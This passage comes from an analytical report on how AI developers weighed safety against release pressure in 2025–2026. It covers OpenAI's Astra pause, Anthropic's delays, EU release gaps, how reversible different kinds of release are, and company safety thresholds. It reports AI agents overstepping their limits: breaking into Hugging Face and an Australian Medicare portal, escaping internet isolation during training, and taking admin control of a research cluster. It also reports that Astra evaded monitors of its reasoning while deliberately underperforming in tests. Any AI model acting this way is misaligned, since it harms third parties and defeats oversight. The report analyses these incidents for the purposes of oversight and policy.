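The next well-documented conflict began on 6 August 2026, when a test result led OpenAI to conclude that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It told the public the next day. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and encryption of the model's parameters. It also began monitoring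 every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model specifically because of cyber risks.

On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly expressed the opposing demand for broad access. *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* (Fiegerman, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company was working to make Astra "generally available" and did not want to keep powerful models "to a chosen few". He said that doing this safely would take a little longer, "but hopefully not too long".

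The delay to Astra's release overlapped with a pause in training that had a different cause. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped its most advanced models from running code or reaching the internet in its research clusters, and decided case by case which work could resume. It also suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned training run, for a future version of Astra, until 28 August, and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first, so the interruption most affected work to make models more capable.

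The new monitoring will continue to require computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of what the monitored models use. At that rate, a company running monitored models on 10,000 chips would need about 2,000 more for monitoring.

This is strong evidence that safety prevailed, because OpenAI named the concern, the work it stopped and the date it resumed the main run. The length of the delay for customers is harder to determine. OpenAI says only that it delayed "parts" of Astra's development and release over several weeks. The model came out 27 days after the first announcement, and some of that time would have gone into ordinary preparation.

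OpenAI also had its own operational reason to slow down, because it depends on a few hundred scarce specialists and needs to keep them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that several people responsible for safety had recently left, including Heidecke, who had defended the shorter tests in 2025. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, thought more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused.

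Anthropic at first argued, in a 186-page report published on 14 August, that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as the company followed the safeguards the report described. Less than three weeks later, it had paused some of its training, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

### GPT-6 Astra as a mixed case

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it reported that the model was better aligned than its predecessor but more dangerous if misused and harder to monitor. The company dealt with the two problems very differently.

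The danger from cyberattacks was concrete. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It did something similar with an operating system. When asked in a separate test to exploit 20 recently published flaws, it found and used two others that nobody had reported.

OpenAI therefore limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. It knowingly gave up some operational reliability for safety, warning that safeguards would at first interfere with legitimate work more than it wanted, including long tasks unrelated to security. If the misalignment monitor flags an agent's action in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue. If the agent is running through the API, the task stops. If a business left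 Astra working overnight, a false alarm could end the job in the first hour.

OpenAI made no comparable sacrifice for monitoring. Astra's written reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and OpenAI found that Astra was also better at controlling what it wrote in that reasoning. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test deliberately, the monitors did not detect it. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, the company called the decline serious, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it would need to strengthen its monitoring, perhaps by also examining activity inside the model.

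OpenAI went ahead anyway for three reasons. Most of the bad results came from tests in which OpenAI had told Astra to evade the monitors. Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks. In other tests, it was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions.

These points are reasonable, but better behaviour does not always make up for weaker monitoring. Suppose an old model attempts something seriously harmful twice in a million tasks and the monitor catches 90% of the attempts, missing 0.2 per million tasks. If a new model makes half as many attempts but the monitor catches only 70% of them, it misses 0.3 per million, which is 50% more. The new model would look better in every test of its behaviour but still do more harm. Whether this is true of Astra depends on how often it would deliberately misbehave in real use, which weaker monitoring makes harder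 to measure.

OpenAI was also under strong pressure to release, as Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the same week. OpenAI could restrict cyber abilities and still sell Astra for everything else, but weak monitoring affects every task, so it had no partial remedy for that. It could have waited for better methods, but it had no idea how long they would take. Safety prevailed over operational demand only where OpenAI could separate the dangerous ability from the product.

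### A second pause in training

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. Within hours, it announced that it had paused training of its latest models. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) describes two of the incidents. At the Department of Education, agents found keys that programmers use to obtain government data, but they collected only public information. Other agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked.

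The incidents did little harm and neither exposed private information, and Altman said the Hugging Face break-in was still the most severe event the company had seen. OpenAI therefore stopped training in response to a warning sign rather than a disaster, whereas NASA failed to stop shuttle flights when it had warning signs about the seals. The political climate was also unhelpful, as President Trump had just told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

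OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it set no date. It also expected to pause again. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, had argued for this kind of pacing after the August pause, saying that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard and that a fixed delay misses the point. A condition is safer than a date if the company applies it honestly, but it is also easier to relax, because outsiders can see when a date has passed and cannot see how confident OpenAI is.

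The pause did not stop new products for long, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than eight weeks later. Nontechnical concerns may also have influenced the timing of the September announcements. Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, notes that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra three days after the pause and a day before AI executives were due to meet Trump, when companies faced new pressure to answer for misuse of their models.

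### What Anthropic delayed in November

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced three separate delays, which some news reports ran together. Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, which it had found inadequate for more capable models. It had held back the full internal deployment of one model and limited its use while staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring. It had also moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei calling the first two "costly delays", although the headline applies the six weeks to the model that Anthropic was already holding back. Scripps News, which carried CNN's report, distinguishes the six-week delay from the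 hold on that model.

A pause in releases keeps a finished product off the market, so the company loses revenue immediately. A delay in pretraining has no immediate effect on revenue or customers, who are affected only when the next model arrives late. A limit on internal use slows the company's own staff, but it is the only one of the three measures that directly reduces the risk from a model the company already has.

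Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had also reassigned dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. This may matter more than the six-week delay, since the value of a delay depends on how people use the time.

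Amodei said the training delay was a precaution, not a response to an incident. He argued that six weeks is substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites an estimate by METR that supports him. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

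Other facts make the delay look like a smaller sacrifice. Anthropic had introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement, so its customers already had new models. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that smaller research projects continued during the delay. The company was also using the time to set up computing systems that would better protect its models from theft. If it needed those systems to train the model safely, it would have spent part of the six weeks building them anyway.

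On the day Anthropic announced the delay, its shares rose about 7% at the opening and closed up 15.9%. The company had been on the stock market for 11 days and had raised $81 billion in its initial public offering. One day's trading can't show that the delay was good for business, since the essay announcing it also contained proposals for new laws and share prices move for many reasons. But the rise is some evidence against the assumption that shareholders will always force a public company to hurry. Earlier in the year, according to Axios, some of Anthropic's investors had wanted Amodei to talk less about the dangers of AI.

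Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that the company sometimes does the right thing despite near-term losses and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. The November delays could have been a voluntary sacrifice or a forced decision. If Anthropic's classifiers really were inadequate, releasing the models might have led to a scandal that hurt the company more than waiting.

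### Models that reached Europe late

All of these cases come from announcements, leaks or scandals. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, avoids that problem by starting from a list of every release the researchers could find. They collected 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared when each model reached the European Union and the United Kingdom with when it reached the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any gap.

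Companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26). The total is 68 cases when calculated from the unrounded percentages. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Nine others had a different main reason, such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or an unfinished product.

The regulation was mostly data protection law, especially on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video seem to have met more obstacles than text-only models. The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, so GovAI attributes the difference between them to the EU's stricter enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. It found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months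 of the period, and regulators could not yet enforce them.

Legal safeguards therefore took priority over launch schedules in these cases, but the delays provide little evidence about dangerous capabilities. A company that keeps a chatbot out of Italy because of a privacy rule has not decided that the chatbot is unsafe, and it has usually released the same model in America.

The delays were also less disruptive than the debate about European regulation might suggest. Nearly nine in ten releases reached the EU on time. The UK never waited for the model ranked highest in capability, and the EU waited only once, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days later as a web app. Even then, European programmers could use the model in their own software from the first day. Meta accounts for a disproportionate share of the gaps. It delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15%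 in the UK.

Delays became rarer, and GovAI found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026. Europeans instead lacked access to some models that companies offered only to selected organisations. American export controls also led Anthropic to withdraw its widely available Fable model and the restricted version of Mythos. GovAI suggests US national security may now be a bigger obstacle to European access than European regulation.

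Because the method uses the United States as its standard of comparison, it does not count a launch as delayed if the company postpones it everywhere. Such data would not show OpenAI's slowing of Astra, or a launch that went ahead everywhere after a rushed test.

### Why the public record may flatter developers

Companies have good reason to announce a launch they delayed for safety and to keep quiet about a test they rushed. Suppose developers make 100 close decisions in a year and safety prevails in 25. If they announce 20 of those 25 delays, and outsiders learn of only 10 of the 75 rushed releases, the public will know of 30 cases. Safety will appear to have prevailed two-thirds of the time, although it did so in only a quarter of the decisions.

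Part of the apparent shift towards safety between 2025 and 2026 may reflect a change in who disclosed the decisions. In 2025, the shortened tests became known because people talked to a journalist, critics noticed that Gemini's model card was missing, and OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update after users had complained. Most of the 2026 decisions became public because companies announced them. However, companies don't always disclose decisions that favour safety. A company may take an extra week without mentioning it, and the delay to Claude 3.7 Sonnet became known through a magazine article.

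Every 2026 delay in the table also came after AI companies began disclosing that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models had hacked Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta reported a similar incident on 5 August and Google on 18 September.

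The incidents were not the only cause of the delays. OpenAI paused training twice in direct response to them, but it slowed Astra partly because of a test result, and Anthropic paused its releases because its classifiers fell short. The incidents probably made it easier to act on such findings. After July, a safety team that wanted three more weeks could point to a break-in instead of a hypothetical risk, and managers knew that customers, employees and politicians were watching. Rasmussen's warning that safety campaigns work only while they keep up the pressure applies here. A better test of the companies' priorities would be whether they accept an expensive delay in a year without incidents.

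None of the delays was a large sacrifice by that standard. Those of known length lasted from several days to about six weeks, and the stated length can overstate the loss. If a model would have finished training on 1 June but its safeguards would not have been ready until 1 July, postponing the training by six weeks delays the release by only two weeks, to the middle of July. A delay may also benefit the company in ways unrelated to preventing harm, such as keeping researchers from resigning or reassuring large customers. The less a company gives up by delaying, the less the delay shows about what it would do if the choice were harder.

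Critics who want AI development to stop consider the delays inadequate for a different reason. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios in August that keeping humans in charge would take more than "a unilateral temporary pause". Pachocki also wanted more than decisions by single companies, and Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying it was important to start building tools for coordinating the pace "across labs and across countries".

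Freedman thought the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally. Anthropic will face both in January 2027. Amodei has promised to extend the training delay if the company is not satisfied with its progress by then. A second delay would do more commercial harm than the first if rivals had released better models in the meantime, and a company that wanted to avoid it could lower its standard for satisfactory progress.

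## What can be undone after a release

If a company lowers its standard and releases a dangerous model, the harm depends partly on what it can still undo. It can withdraw the model. It can try to reverse the model's effects, for instance by restoring a deleted file or replacing a stolen password. It can also keep the ability to notice when something is wrong with the system and then stop or change it. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days, but the withdrawal did not help anyone who had already acted on its bad advice.

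*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) defines an irreversible decision as one with a large expected cost of reversal, whether physical, financial, legal or political. By this definition, a release can become hard to reverse even if the company could switch the model off in a minute, because its users would not accept losing it.

### Removing GPT-4o

A hosted model runs on its developer's own servers, so the developer can withdraw it quickly. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who said in a popular post that GPT-4o "wasn't just a tool for me" and had helped with anxiety and depression.

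That Sunday, Altman announced that GPT-4o would return, after what Gizmodo described as 72 hours of open revolt. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* says instead that OpenAI gave way within 24 hours. The company soon made GPT-4o available by default to all paying subscribers, and VentureBeat reported that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

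OpenAI removed GPT-4o for the second time on 13 February 2026, about six months after the first removal, and announced it 15 days in advance. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. By then, it had used their comments to improve GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, giving them more of what people missed, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

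Out of 100 million users, the 0.1% who chose GPT-4o would be 100,000 people. The share was probably higher among those who had a choice, since OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. Even the second removal was partial, because outside programmers could still use GPT-4o in their own software.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, so the episode does not show how users would react if a company withdrew a model because it was dangerous. Users might accept the loss more readily if they believed the model was dangerous. But a company facing a serious danger could not spend six months building a replacement that people liked, and the users most attached to a model may be the least willing to believe it is harming them.

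Businesses can depend on a model for more practical reasons. A developer can withdraw a model in a minute, but a hospital that has built its appointment system around it may need weeks to test another. A developer that expects to withdraw models in emergencies could reduce the disruption by keeping an older version ready and encouraging important customers to practise switching to it.

A company can restore a hosted model after withdrawing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A company that is unsure whether a model is dangerous can therefore suspend the model while it investigates, though this will anger some customers.

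### Weights that cannot be pulled back

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't suspend the model afterwards. In July 2025, days before OpenAI was due to release its first open-weight model since GPT-2, Sam Altman postponed the release, writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". According to Silicon UK, he wanted time to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and he gave no new date. OpenAI had already postponed the release once, a month earlier.

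The delay gave competitors more time to improve their models, and OpenAI wanted its own to outperform other open ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek had attracted worldwide attention that January with cheap and capable open models, and Alibaba and Baidu had since taken the same approach. OpenAI published the weights in August.

An open-weight model needs different tests from a hosted one. When a company tests a hosted model, it can count the filters and monitors around the model as part of the system. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them and retrain it to stop refusing. Suppose a model helps with one dangerous request in 1,000 when its developer finishes it, but with 900 in 1,000 after a week of hostile retraining. The decision to release the weights should depend on the second figure. The developer therefore has to try to make its own model as dangerous as a determined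 attacker could, and then decide whether the result is acceptable.

Even that test covers only the methods that exist when it is run. The weights will still be available in three years, when people may know better ways to retrain them and have cheaper computers.

A safeguard built into the weights also has to withstand the most skilled attacker, because once one person removes it and publishes the altered model, even people with no skill can download that model. If removing a safeguard costs $100,000, this may stop a lone criminal from doing it himself, but it won't stop him from using a copy that somebody else has altered. The safeguard may still give people time to prepare defences.

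The permanence of open weights has advantages for users. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in of July 2026, it first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen passwords in the attack records from leaving the company.

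Hugging Face has an interest in open models because its business is sharing them, but its advice to defenders is sensible. It recommends vetting a capable model and having it ready to run before an emergency. It also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A model that nobody can switch off or restrict is more dependable for a security team, but it also leaves the developer unable to withdraw it from criminals.

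### What a rollback leaves behind

Because an agent acts directly, a rollback may come too late. Lonkar notes that restoring an agent's earlier configuration does not reverse the effects it has already had outside the system. If an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong customer, the company can restore last month's version of the agent, but the customer still has the file.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much work an AI incident can leave for other people. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging system, and copied some private test data to a public page. They also got into a customer's application on another cloud service, Modal.

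OpenAI isolated the weights of the internal research model that was mainly responsible for the attack. This prevented further harm from that model, but Hugging Face still had to repair its own systems. It closed the security flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, and replaced the credentials that the agents had reached. As a precaution, it also began replacing many other credentials and advised its users to replace theirs. It hired outside investigators and reported the attack to the police. Hugging Face began this work without knowing whose model had attacked it, because OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

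Some effects are much easier to reverse than others. A company can replace a password that may have been read, which makes the old one useless, but it can't do this with a private document. Hugging Face also had to establish what had happened before it could be sure what needed repair. It used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and found no sign that the agents had altered the public models on its site.

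Such findings are only as reliable as the records behind them. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that the lack of a large transfer in the logs investigators reviewed does not prove that no data left. Hugging Face's first account mentioned only internal data and credentials, and an update on 27 July added customers' content. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported that OpenAI also found more affected organisations than it had first announced.

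### The Medicare portal

Repair can't begin until somebody notices the harm. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching Australia's public spending on medicines when a government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance, refused it some information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent got around the refusal and reached both public and non-public files. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that it also wrote files onto an internal server.

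OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it occurred, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. It waited another 30 days before telling the Australian government, in an email to a department's general address. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, 96 days after the breach.

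After an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government health portal, the government closed the portal, moved its data to a more secure system and began a forensic investigation. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The agent had seen combined statistics and the names of internal files, and the government has since published the information. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

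The outcome was mild because the data was harmless, and the response contributed little. If the files had contained medical histories, closing the portal three months later would not have protected people whose histories the agent had already copied elsewhere.

OpenAI has faced a smaller version of that problem. By mid-September, it had found that its agents had published 53 images from ChatGPT users online. InfoCity's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей* (2026) reports that most were gone by then and that OpenAI was asking hosting companies to remove the rest. Hosting companies can't delete copies that visitors have saved, so a published image is as hard to recall as published weights.

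Because repair is so uncertain, several proposals limit what an agent may do. Shu and Wei would give AI systems no authority over irreversible decisions, such as shutting down critical infrastructure, and would require people to approve them. They argue that this could keep people in control without proof that the AI is always right. Their argument is purely theoretical, and it assumes that people can recognise an irreversible decision in advance, but nobody would have identified looking up medicine statistics as one.

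A broader rule is to give an agent only the permissions its task requires. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommend this and suggest that developers also consider every action a tool makes possible, including those they don't intend. An agent that only needs to read public statistics doesn't need to write files. But the Medicare agent didn't have permission to enter the internal server either, so developers have to set limits that the agent can't get around.

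Developers can also interrupt an agent partway through a task. OpenAI built a monitor for one of its long-running models that examines the whole task for signs that the agent is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. Pausing an agent before it takes an irreversible action is far more useful than attempting a rollback afterward.

### Two and a half hours to stop an agent

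A monitor protects people only if its alarm leads to action. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training that was supposed to be isolated from the internet reached a public chatbot. It was trying to identify the author of a blog post, and its search tool had returned nothing useful. Five days later, OpenAI announced a training pause and gave this incident as the main reason.

Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) gives the times. The agent received its first reply from outside at 9:50. OpenAI's monitoring system raised its highest level of alert 12 minutes later, and a reviewer saw it at 10:05. The run should then have stopped automatically. It did not, and this left staff confused about whether they ought to stop it. Somebody finally did so by hand at 12:34. (Mint and Mediafax say the alert took about 15 minutes, apparently counting from the agent's first contact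 with the chatbot and not from the first reply.)

If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts applied to this alert, staff should have stopped the run by about 10:32, two hours before they did. The UK AI Security Institute was faster in July, when it detected unauthorised activity during its own tests of OpenAI models. OpenAI says the institute contained it within roughly an hour.

The delay did no known harm, because the agent spent the time asking the chatbot questions. It sent a test question about the capital of France, then 18 more. OpenAI described the incident as much less severe than some earlier ones. But agents can do a lot in two and a half hours. If the 17,000 events that Hugging Face recorded had been spread evenly over two days, about 890 would have occurred in a period as long as the delay.

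An automatic stop can act faster than one that waits for a person, but it will also interrupt work because of false alarms, as Infobae points out. Suppose 99 out of 100 top-level alerts are false, and restarting a run after each one wastes an hour. Automatic stops would then waste 99 hours of work to end one real escape two and a half hours sooner. That is well worth it if the agent is copying medical records, but not if it is asking about France. Staff may not know which it is doing, so the rule has to be based on the worst that the agent could plausibly do. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without human involvement.

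The 15-minute alert may also be better than OpenAI's usual performance. When the company looked further, it found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and its monitoring had underrated the severity of some of them. Mediafax explains that some alerts had recorded an escape as unsuccessful because the agent didn't get the information it was looking for, even though its requests had reached the outside world.

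After an agent bypassed its internet restrictions, OpenAI added two independent barriers, either of which would have blocked the agent's route. It also decided never to resume training that model. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its training had already "correctly penalised this behaviour", so it had no obvious fault in the scoring to fix. Before a release, a developer can abandon a model and start a new training run, losing only time and computing power.

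Stix and colleagues grade losses of control separately by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm. They call events that are fairly easy to contain "deviations". "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, while "strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. The incidents of summer 2026 would probably all count as deviations. On this scale, a slow response can turn a minor event into a worse one, even if the agent's abilities and aims stay the same.

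### Keeping the strongest models inside

If public releases are hard to undo, a company might keep its strongest models to itself. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that people at both companies were debating this in November. She drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the discussions. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

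Under one proposal, the companies would use their best models internally and sell products for business, science and mathematics without giving outsiders direct access to them. This would prevent outsiders from misusing a model, and the company could switch it off without facing protests like those over GPT-4o. Mills does not say how many employees favour the idea.

An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

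The break-in at Hugging Face supports Anthropic's answer. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible, and it ran the tests without its usual safeguards, which left the model less protected than the company's public products. OpenAI later found, in the same kind of test, that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce how often a model tried to compromise computer systems by more than a hundredfold. At a hundredfold difference, 1,000 unprotected internal runs would produce as many attempts as 100,000 protected ones, so a company can lose the benefit of having few users if it relaxes its safeguards for them.

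OpenAI also had an earlier chance to correct the problem. In late May, a team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail, and the security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. But the people in charge of that repair did not realise what the agents had been doing, and the tests resumed with the cause uncorrected. By 8 July, the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring, which had not been running on those tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

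Internal use can also directly threaten developers' ability to correct a model. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI could still stop the tests, but an agent with that much control might disable the tools its developers would use to stop or correct it, leaving them like the engineers who lost their only link to Viking 1. A public chatbot rarely has that much access to the computers used to run and supervise it.

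A company that uses its best model only internally still has to protect outsiders from it, but fewer people are looking for faults because outside security researchers, customers and journalists can't examine it. Some of Mills's sources feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, and secrecy would make this harder to detect.

### What each form of release leaves open

The table compares the forms of release described at the start of the report. It assumes that the developer of a hosted model has kept an earlier version to return to.

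| Form of release | Withdrawing the model | Reversing its effects | Keeping the ability to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Quick, and no customer loses access | Feasible inside the company, but harder if the model reaches outsiders | Good if monitoring covers tests and the model can't interfere with it |
| Restricted access | Quick, for one user or all of them | Easier to trace, because the company knows who had access | Good, though there are fewer users to report problems |
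| Staged release | Quick early on, and harder as more people rely on the model | Fewer cases to repair if the fault appears at an early step | Good for faults that appear at a small scale |
| General release through the company's servers | Technically quick, but users may resist or need a replacement | Difficult, with many users and outsiders affected | Good for the model itself, if the company notices the fault |
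| Open weights | Impossible for copies that people have downloaded | Difficult, and the developer may never hear of the harm | Lost for existing copies, unless their owners choose to install a fix |

An agent's effects are harder to reverse if it has internet access, whatever the form of release, because they can reach people who have never used the model.

The evidence about withdrawal is the strongest, although no company has had to withdraw a dangerous model that millions of people had relied on for months. Evidence about effects is weaker because most of it comes from the companies whose agents caused the harm. OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations its agents may have affected, and expects its review to take several more months. For open weights, the table covers only the developer's loss of control, which is certain. The harm that follows depends on how much effort it takes to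 remove a model's safeguards and on whether criminals could have obtained a similar model elsewhere.

The last column is the hardest to judge. The response times come from a few detected incidents, so they exclude any agent that avoided detection. Staff might also act faster than OpenAI's did on 20 September if an agent were obviously doing damage, or more slowly if it gave them a convincing explanation.

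## Whether rules can protect a delay from commercial pressure

Nobody can fully undo a bad release, so it matters whether a company sticks to a decision to wait once waiting becomes expensive. A company that decides case by case has to argue for caution again before every launch, often with a competitor's launch a few days away. A rule made in advance could settle the argument earlier, as an error budget does for outages. The company could also give the decision to somebody who doesn't lose money by waiting.

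### Company thresholds

A safety framework is supposed to stop a release when a model crosses a danger threshold and the required safeguards are not ready. The company sets the threshold before it sees the results, as it does with the limits in a canary release. In ordinary risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation also sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage.

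Thresholds have sometimes worked as intended. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra, so it stopped internal work that lacked the stricter safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic was unsure whether Claude Opus 4 needed the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), one of its own thresholds, and applied them as a precaution.

But a company can also write exceptions into its own rules. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

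The exception has a reasonable basis, because withholding an ability that criminals can already get elsewhere protects few people. But several companies can use the same reasoning. Suppose a rival's model has created a 10% chance of a disaster, and each further unprotected model would add one percentage point. Each company could call its own addition small, but if ten companies released such models, the risk would double to 20%.

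In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without fully doing so. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had made the 2023 version "outdated", and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. The original commitment had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was approaching the next level, which the current policy did not include in detail. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up document but left it out of its main list of revisions.

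The lapse did little harm by itself, since Anthropic had determined that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 protections. It matters because a company that defines the next level only after building the next model chooses the standard already knowing what would pass. Anthropic told Obsolete that it could not change the policy at will. The chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust meant to hold the company to account. This makes changes more deliberate, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company a veto.

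Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

Critics answer that a company most needs such a commitment when its competitors are not pausing, so a promise that lapses whenever they carry on gives way to the pressure it was meant to resist. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this objection to Anthropic's later pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

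Anthropic's argument depends on whether it is more careful than whoever would overtake it, and whether its lead makes others more careful too. Even if both are true, the critics are right that the rule no longer protects a delay. Anthropic was still willing to wait after dropping the commitment, and it postponed training and releases nine months later, but those delays depended on what its leaders thought in November.

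There is a good case for letting companies revise their frameworks. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares early commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases and then improves as it finds faults. Rigorous standards could take decades to develop, so he would rather have rough ones now. He suggests that critics pay less attention to missing justifications and more to how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions.

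His argument supports revising a rule because someone has learned that it measures the wrong thing, but gives much less support to relaxing one because compliance has become expensive. Outsiders can find it hard to tell these reasons apart, but timing helps. A company that relaxed rules only for models it had not yet started training would have less opportunity to rewrite a rule for a product about to break it.

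### Evaluators inside the company

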